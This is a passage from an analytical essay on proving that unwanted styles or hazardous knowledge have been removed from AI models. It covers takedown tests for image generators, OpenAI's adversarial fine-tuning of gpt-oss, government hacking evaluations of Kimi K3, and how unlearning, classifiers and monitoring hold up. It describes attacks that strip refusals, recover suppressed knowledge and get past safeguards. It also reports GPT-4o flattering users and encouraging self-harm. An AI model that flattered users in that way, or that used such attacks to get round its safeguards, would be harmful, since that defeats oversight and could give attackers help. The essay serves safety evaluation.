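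| Copies of a particular work | Titles, captions and descriptions no longer produce a near-copy; where weights can count as a copy, there is also evidence of removal |
| Use of works in training | The works are absent from the data used to train the model now on offer |

For a style, the fairest comparison is between prompts that name the artist and the same prompts without the name. A general request for a fantasy painting may produce something slightly like Rutkowski's work because many painters share those features, and he has no claim over all of them. The comparison also corrects for some of the judge's mistakes. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of pictures really are imitations, and that the judge recognises a fraction $h$ of the imitations and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the other pictures. The share it reports is

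$$q = hp + f(1-p) = f + (h-f)p$$

If the judge is equally accurate on both sets of pictures, subtracting one reported share from the other removes the false alarms:

$$q_{\text{name}} - q_{\text{plain}} = (h-f)(p_{\text{name}} - p_{\text{plain}})$$

Moon and colleagues' judge had $h = 0.825$ and $f = 0.047$, so $h - f = 0.778$. If it flagged imitations in 6% of pictures with the name and 5% without it, the name would actually increase the imitation rate by about $0.01/0.778$, or 1.3 percentage points.

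The size of the test also matters, because with 1,000 pictures in each group, chance alone could shift the reported difference by about two points in either direction. With 10,000 in each, the plausible range for the real effect would be about 0.5 to 2.1 points. If the limit were two points, or one extra imitation in fifty pictures, this model would narrowly fail the larger test because the top of that range is above the limit.

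Reworded prompts should include misspellings, other languages and titles of the artist's well-known works. They shouldn't include a bare description such as "a dragon in golden light", because anyone is free to paint that. A style takedown shouldn't have to withstand Concept Inversion, which needs example pictures and a new search, because someone prepared to do that could train an add-on instead. For intimate fakes, however, testers should try optimised prompts and uploaded photographs before a company calls the safeguard adequate, because one picture can seriously harm the person in it.

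The artist should be able to contest the measure of similarity. They could choose the reference works, see a random sample of the test pictures, and ask for a blind panel if they disagree with the company's score. For the panel's pass mark, pictures generated without the artist's name would again be a better comparison than genuine works by a similar artist. In the ESD user study, the unedited model's imitations scored only slightly higher than such genuine works, so a model could nearly pass without any erasure. For a realistic face, the panel could judge whether people who know the person recognise them, which is close to the "readily identifiable" test in the NO FAKES Act.

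A takedown should also have a limit on how much it damages other artists' styles. The company should report which styles were damaged most, because an average can hide the loss of a single style. If two erasure methods pass the test for Van Gogh but one also erases Renoir, as ESD did in Moon and colleagues' examples, the company should use the other. It should test randomly chosen artists as well as those whose styles are most like Van Gogh's, because erasing a style can damage dissimilar styles almost as much as similar ones.

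Monitoring has to continue after release because, as Yuan and colleagues showed, further training on other styles can bring an erased one back. A company should therefore repeat the test whenever it updates the model. Before releasing weights openly, it could also fine-tune a copy on unrelated pictures and check whether the artist's name produces the style again, since it can't control what people do with their copies after release. On a hosted service, it can offer artists a way to report new wordings that produce their style. Blocking a reported phrase within 48 hours, the deadline in the Take It Down Act, should be feasible, though editing the weights and retesting them would take longer.

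A takedown should require proof about training data only when the dispute is about that data. Testing the pictures a model generates can't provide this proof, because Dai and Gifford found that leaving one artist's works out of a large collection may hardly change the output. The developer would have to identify the works and their copies, then show that a new training run excluded them and produced the model it now offers. An outside auditor could check those records without publishing the whole dataset. If an artist objects only to imitations, this process would be expensive and might not reduce them.

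### The case for more and the case for less

Artists have good reasons to want more than this. A company can pass the style test while profiting from a model trained on their paintings without consent. The artist also has to discover the problem and approach each company separately. According to BusinessCloud, Getty said it had spent millions of pounds on its case against one developer, and it blamed a lack of transparency rules for the difficulty of protecting creative works. Very few painters could afford such a case, and only the developer can produce its training records. It should therefore have to produce them once an artist has reasonable grounds to think their work was in the training data, such as a match in a public dataset.

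Some artists will also want the style removed from the weights, so that no unusual prompt can recover it. That is harder to justify when the complaint is about imitation, because thorough removal would do more damage to other artists' styles, and a hobbyist could still restore the erased style in minutes from a few paintings.

Developers can reply that copyright doesn't protect style, so any style takedown gives artists more than the law requires. They also have reason to worry about removing too much. The industry group NetChoice told Roll Call that the NO FAKES Act would give platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content, since penalties could reach $750,000 per work. A company facing similar penalties over its image generator might block every picture of a politician, including the satire and commentary that the bill exempts. For public figures, a takedown should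 therefore block realistic pictures that could deceive people and still allow obvious caricature.

Another fair objection is that testing takes a lot of computing time. FLUX took 5.5 seconds per picture in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. At that speed, generating 20,000 pictures for one artist would take about 31 hours on one graphics processor, and doing so for 1,000 artists would take about three and a half years. A company could run the full test once for each takedown, then test 1,000 pictures per artist after each update, which would take about an hour and a half. It would repeat the full test only if the smaller one found a problem.

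Companies should also describe the result accurately. A company that has passed the style test can tell an artist that their name no longer produces recognisable imitations on its service, but it should claim to have removed their work from the model only if it has retrained the model without that work.

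## What should prove that hazardous knowledge is gone

Removing an artist's style can be good enough even if the model still produces one extra imitation in every fifty pictures. A failure rate like that is unacceptable for hazardous knowledge, because the harm depends on whether anyone gets enough help to carry out an attack. A model that gives no hazardous answers to 1,000 random prompts may still give one to someone who keeps trying.

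Time matters too, and it matters much more once the weights are public. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each month of finding a way to get serious help from a model. If the developer hosts the model and closes the gap within a month, the total risk from that gap is about 1%. If people can download the weights and go on using them for five years, the chance that somebody succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 45\%$$

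*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open models with two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

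### A limit on the help an attacker gains

"The knowledge is gone" is too vague to test. A better claim puts a limit on how much the model helps. Take attackers with a given budget and level of skill, and let $S(m)$ be their chance of success with model $m$, using the best attack they can find and anything else that is public. Let $m_U$ be the unlearned model, $m_R$ a never-trained model, and $\varnothing$ no model at all. The developer should then show that

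$$S(m_U) - S(m_R) \le \delta_1 \quad\text{and}\quad S(m_U) - S(\varnothing) \le \delta_2$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are small limits that somebody has fixed in advance. The attackers may retrain the never-trained model as well, so the developer doesn't get the blame for what they taught it themselves.

The two limits measure different things. Suppose attackers succeed 12% of the time with the unlearned model, 11% with the never-trained one and 3% with public sources alone. The unlearning has worked almost perfectly, since attackers do only one percentage point better than with a model that never saw the material. But they are still four times as likely to succeed as with public sources alone, perhaps because the model reasons well about documents they give it. A developer who reported only the comparison with the never-trained model would therefore mislead people about safety, even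 though the report on removal was accurate.

### Where companies set the limit

The large developers have published safety frameworks that describe how capable a model can become before it needs stronger protection. They define these thresholds by how much the model helps a user, but they measure that help against different baselines.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets them create known threats. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for models that help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. It has another for models that could replace a scarce expert, so that a well-funded team developing a new weapon would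 not have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The test in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is whether a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale".

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 |
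| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, uplift level 1 (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) | People with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |

None of these thresholds includes a number. According to the commentary on OpenAI's framework, it is unclear whether High means enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, that could mean one success or 10,000.

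The thresholds for hacking are more concrete. OpenAI's High level covers a model that automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the level above it, Critical, as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

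In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking. OpenAI offered the model as a service it believes it can control, without claiming that the hacking ability was gone. A company that releases a model's weights could not argue that it has this control.

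Google and OpenAI also consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what other public models already pose. This is reasonable for a single release but can fail badly over many. If each of ten open models raises attackers' chance of success by one percentage point over the last, each passes a two-point limit, but together they raise it by ten points. OpenAI warned of this problem in its study of gpt-oss and recommended looking at absolute risk as well. This is a good reason to keep $\varnothing$ fixed, either as a world without AI models or as a world with the models of a stated year.

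### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI set out to determine whether attackers could fine-tune the model until it reached High capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). It also set out to determine whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

The company imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good tools for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. It then carried out the attack, first by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's general ability.

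For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because earlier work had shown that browsing substantially improved scores. The training material included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so WMDP could no longer serve as a test. One of the replacement test sets requires long written answers about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero on it because it refused to answer, so testing that version alone would not have shown what the weights could do. After the fine-tuning, the model's score passed the experts' baseline of 20%.

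The model still did much worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For one test of this skill, scientists wrote out 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, with three questions on each. Twelve other experts answered some of the questions for comparison. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3, an OpenAI model below the High threshold, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing.

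For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 practice challenges, used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop, and saved the professional-level challenges for the final test. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No model in the comparison completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field, and the company released it.

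This is the most thorough test of its kind that a developer has published, and it sets a useful precedent for budget and effort. But it tests capability, and the model passed largely because it wasn't capable enough, so the test shows very little about removal. OpenAI had cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets by about half, then compared it with o4-mini, which had the full amount. With refusals trained away in both, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. Halving the data leaves plenty of copies of most facts, so this result is weak evidence against the much stricter filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

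OpenAI also didn't try further pretraining its model on the documents it had filtered out, and it says that doing so might raise the scores. An attacker who wanted the missing facts would try this. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other open models in its comparison, so it probably underestimated them, which would make its own model look more capable by comparison.

### Testing Kimi K3

Governments can run their own tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3. Moonshot had launched the model on 16 July and planned to release it openly by 27 July. The two agencies published preliminary results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

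They used two kinds of task. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards taking control. In a simulation called The Last Ones, the model attempts a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leading American models ran with their outer safeguards switched off. Their ExploitBench score comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

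| Measure | GLM-5.2, the previous best open model | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was far behind on every average, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts at The Last Ones. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it access. The complete run matters more than the average of 17 steps because an attacker can rerun the model. If the true success rate is 10%, ten more attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time.

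Small tests also leave the true success rate uncertain. One success in ten is compatible with a rate anywhere from below 1% to about 44%. Zero in 41 is compatible with a rate as high as 7%, assuming the tasks are a fair sample. And the simulated network was easier than a real one, since it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so the evaluators had no refusals to remove. The assessment covers only hacking and does not describe any fine-tuning. It was therefore a quick measurement of the model as people would first receive it, not of what an attacker could turn it into. Moonshot released the weights anyway, under a licence that, according to TechInformed, lets people use, modify and share them. In October the company introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test, so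 within about three months the assessment no longer described Moonshot's most capable model.

Delaying open models' hacking skills still has some value. The British institute put the gap between open and leading closed models at four to seven months, according to The Decoder, and said that this gives defenders "a short window to prepare", as quoted in Import AI (2026). Defenders can use the stronger closed models during that time to find and repair security flaws. According to Google's framework, automated defence is expected to limit the damage if somebody steals a model with dangerous hacking skills, but defences against some chemical and biological threats are hard to build. Delaying an open model's biological knowledge by six months therefore helps less unless somebody uses the time to build those defences.

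### What other developers report

Few developers of open models publish anything comparable. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, often in only a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss report described a test in which somebody tampered with the model, and none described training the model to resist tampering. Companies may have done more than they wrote down, but outsiders can't rely on tests that weren't reported.

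Casper and colleagues also found that defences do much worse when other researchers test them. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. This difference need not involve dishonesty, because people who design a defence tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind while designing it.

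Outside testing is useful only if the results come out in time. A former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department writes in Just Security that the American centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months.

### Does unlearning have to survive fine-tuning?

Many tamper-resistance researchers would count unlearning as a safeguard only if it survives strong fine-tuning. Their best argument is that an attack costs little. O'Brien and colleagues' longest runs took 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost $68 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour. That price is unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack, so a safeguard that fails at that price protects only against people who don't try to break it. Developers can also learn things from fine-tuning that they can't learn from ordinary questions,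 because fine-tuning often exposes knowledge that unlearning had only hidden.

This argument also applies to closed models, because a thief can fine-tune a stolen model as easily as a downloaded one. In its policy, Anthropic asks developers to show that users and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using a company's products or stealing its model weights.

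However, no model can meet this demand literally, because even a model never trained on hazardous text will learn the hazardous knowledge if given enough of that text and enough training. A fair test is whether the unlearned model needs about as much data, money and expertise to learn it as the never-trained model does. How much protection that gives depends on how hard the right text is to collect. If a novice could collect it in a weekend, even perfect removal would delay them by only that long. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how hard the text is to collect.

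Companies that host their models can argue that this is the wrong test for them. Their users can't fine-tune the model without permission, and unlearning is only one of several obstacles to misuse. Anthropic (2026) lists four others in its plan for Claude, first published in 2024: controls on who gets access, classifiers that check prompts and answers as they appear, slower monitoring afterwards, and a quick response to newly discovered jailbreaks.

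The developer has to test the unlearned model and the classifiers together, because the same attack, such as a request disguised as vaccine research, might get past both. Suppose the model gives useful help in 10% of skilled attacks and the classifiers miss 5% of attacks. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of attacks get past both. If the classifiers miss half of the attacks that beat the model, the figure is 5%.

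Monitoring also makes persistence risky. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. If a hosted service noticed only 1% of such attempts, the chance of noticing at least one in 367 would be

$$1 - 0.99^{367} \approx 97\%$$

An attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts, and detecting an attempt helps only if somebody acts on it. Still, detection is possible on a hosted model, whereas anyone who has downloaded the weights can make all 367 attempts in private. Suppression is a reasonable layer of protection for a hosted model, provided the company keeps the weights secure and doesn't describe the knowledge as removed. Whether it is worth using depends on how much it hinders legitimate users. RMU halved one model's virology score, and a company with good classifiers might prefer to keep the virology knowledge.

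A more sceptical view is that neither group should put much effort into removal, because models can increasingly look things up. Shumailov and colleagues argued that a user could give a model the missing facts, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did use abstracts supplied in the prompt. If the model has a browser, the user doesn't need to know which document to supply. On this view, removal would be effective only if the developer also stopped the model from using hazardous text that it finds. But a safeguard that could do this reliably could also stop the model from using hazardous text that it remembers, so the removal would be unnecessary.

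That argument is strong for hosted models with web access, but weaker where the facts are not on the web. Some of OpenAI's biology questions concern practical knowledge that people may get only by contacting a paper's authors or knowing others in the field. If a model has picked up such knowledge from scattered remarks in its training data, an attacker may have no document to give the model after removal. Browsing also did little for hacking. OpenAI's fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

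A model that knows nothing about a subject may also be bad at searching for information on it. Human experts find better answers online than novices do because they know which terms to use and which sources to distrust. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models but know of no direct test on large models.

A test that compared the original and unlearned models, each with and without search, would settle much of the disagreement. Suppose that without search, novices succeed in 18% of tasks with the original model and 6% with the unlearned one, but with search they succeed in 20% and 19%. Removal would look very effective in the usual test but be nearly worthless in practice. If the figures with search were 20% and 9%, removal would be well worth doing. Until somebody runs this test at scale, a developer shouldn't claim that a model is safe based on results without search.

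### A standard for each form of access

What a developer has to prove should depend on what an attacker can do with the model.

| Form of access | What an attacker can do | What the developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored chat | Reword requests, retry and open new accounts | The whole service withstands skilled testers who have weeks to adapt, and the company can close a gap quickly |
| Monitored service with search, tools or uploads | Also find or supply missing facts | The same with every tool switched on, including for tasks split into harmless-looking requests |
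| Fine-tuning on the company's computers | Also train the model on chosen data | The company screens the data and repeats the hazard tests on the customer's version |
| Downloadable weights | Change anything, in private and for as long as they like | The bare model stays within both limits, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, after the strongest attacks testers can manage |

The three hosted forms require protection against theft, because stolen weights put the model in the last row, but they don't require proof of removal.

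For open weights, the test report should begin with the attacker's budget in money, staff time and data. The number of training steps is a poor substitute, since thousands of steps can cost very little. The test should cover at least two budgets. One might allow $1,000 and only material that a novice could find. The other should match the team in Anthropic's threshold, with several million dollars and recent PhDs, and should include a well-chosen collection of hazardous text. If attackers can recover the knowledge only with the large budget, removal is protecting people from novices but not from organised groups, and whoever decides on the release should know that.

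Testers have to try a broad range of attacks. They should fine-tune models both by updating all the weights and by training add-ons such as LoRA, at learning rates from very low to the point where training breaks down. They should train on hazardous text, related harmless text and unrelated text. They should also use reinforcement learning with tools, as OpenAI did, and cancel directions in the activations, as Łucki and colleagues did. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken a model's safeguards, including deleting some of its weights, storing the weights less precisely and merging them with another model's. Researchers have not yet tried these changes properly against models built to resist tampering.

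Evaluators should also test attacks in combination. For example, fine-tuning followed by a prompt that supplies the missing facts defeated all of O'Brien and colleagues' defences. Evaluators should judge a defence by its result against the most successful attack, not by its average over all attacks.

When testers try many attacks, the best one's score may be partly luck, so they need one set of questions to choose the attack and another to score it, as in OpenAI's hacking test. The scoring questions should be unpublished, such as questions about laboratory procedures that experts have never put online, and their answers should not be deducible from the training material. Public sets such as WMDP are unsuitable because attackers and developers can both train on them.

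Multiple-choice scores are useful for a first check, but the decision should rest on open-ended tasks. For biology, novices would plan or carry out harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. Some would use the unlearned model, some a model never trained on the hazardous knowledge, and some only public sources. Both models would have access to search. Such trials need many people, because if about 10% of participants succeed and each group has 50 members, chance alone can shift the difference between two groups by about 12 percentage points either way. Narrowing that to two points would take about 1,700 people per group. Automated tasks can supply some of the evidence, especially in hacking, where a computer can check the result.

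Training a full-size model without the hazardous material, to serve as a comparison, may cost too much. A developer who filtered the training data already has something close to such a model. A developer who relies on unlearning could train two smaller models, one with the hazardous material and one without, then apply the same unlearning to the first and compare the two. The results won't carry over perfectly to the full-size model, because a larger model may work out more from what remains.

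People outside the company should run the final attacks, with access to the weights and freedom to choose their methods. They should be able to publish their conclusions before the release, leaving out only hazardous detail. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages, so that people can study it before the weights become public. Moonshot planned only 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, which is too short for the tests described here. Several months as a hosted service would be more realistic, and Moonshot could have earned money from the model during that time.

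If the upper end of the plausible range for either difference is above its limit, the developer should keep the weights private. This standard will sometimes block a safe model because the test was too small to show that it is safe. That is a real downside, since open models let independent researchers study AI and let people use it without depending on a few companies. But the developer should still wait, because it can run a larger test next month and release the model then, and it can't take back weights once they are public.

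### What such tests cannot show

No set of attacks can prove that the knowledge is gone. A failed attack shows only that this particular attack, with the resources used, didn't recover the knowledge. Someone may later find a better attack, as happened with the unlearning method RMU.

The tests also rely on substitute tasks, because nobody can responsibly check whether a novice could make a weapon. A novice who fails at a harmless laboratory task might have succeeded with more time or with help from a friend who knew the field, and one who succeeds might still be unable to obtain the materials for an attack. If a model helped one extra person in 10,000 succeed, that might be enough for a catastrophe, but even a trial with 1,700 people in each group would almost certainly miss an effect that small.

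Passing also doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or has it but is too weak to use it. This distinction matters because downloaded weights stay the same while the tools around them improve. In 2028 someone could connect a model released today to better search software, or have a stronger model plan the work and use the older one only for facts. A model that passed because it was bad at planning might then become dangerous, and its developer couldn't withdraw it.
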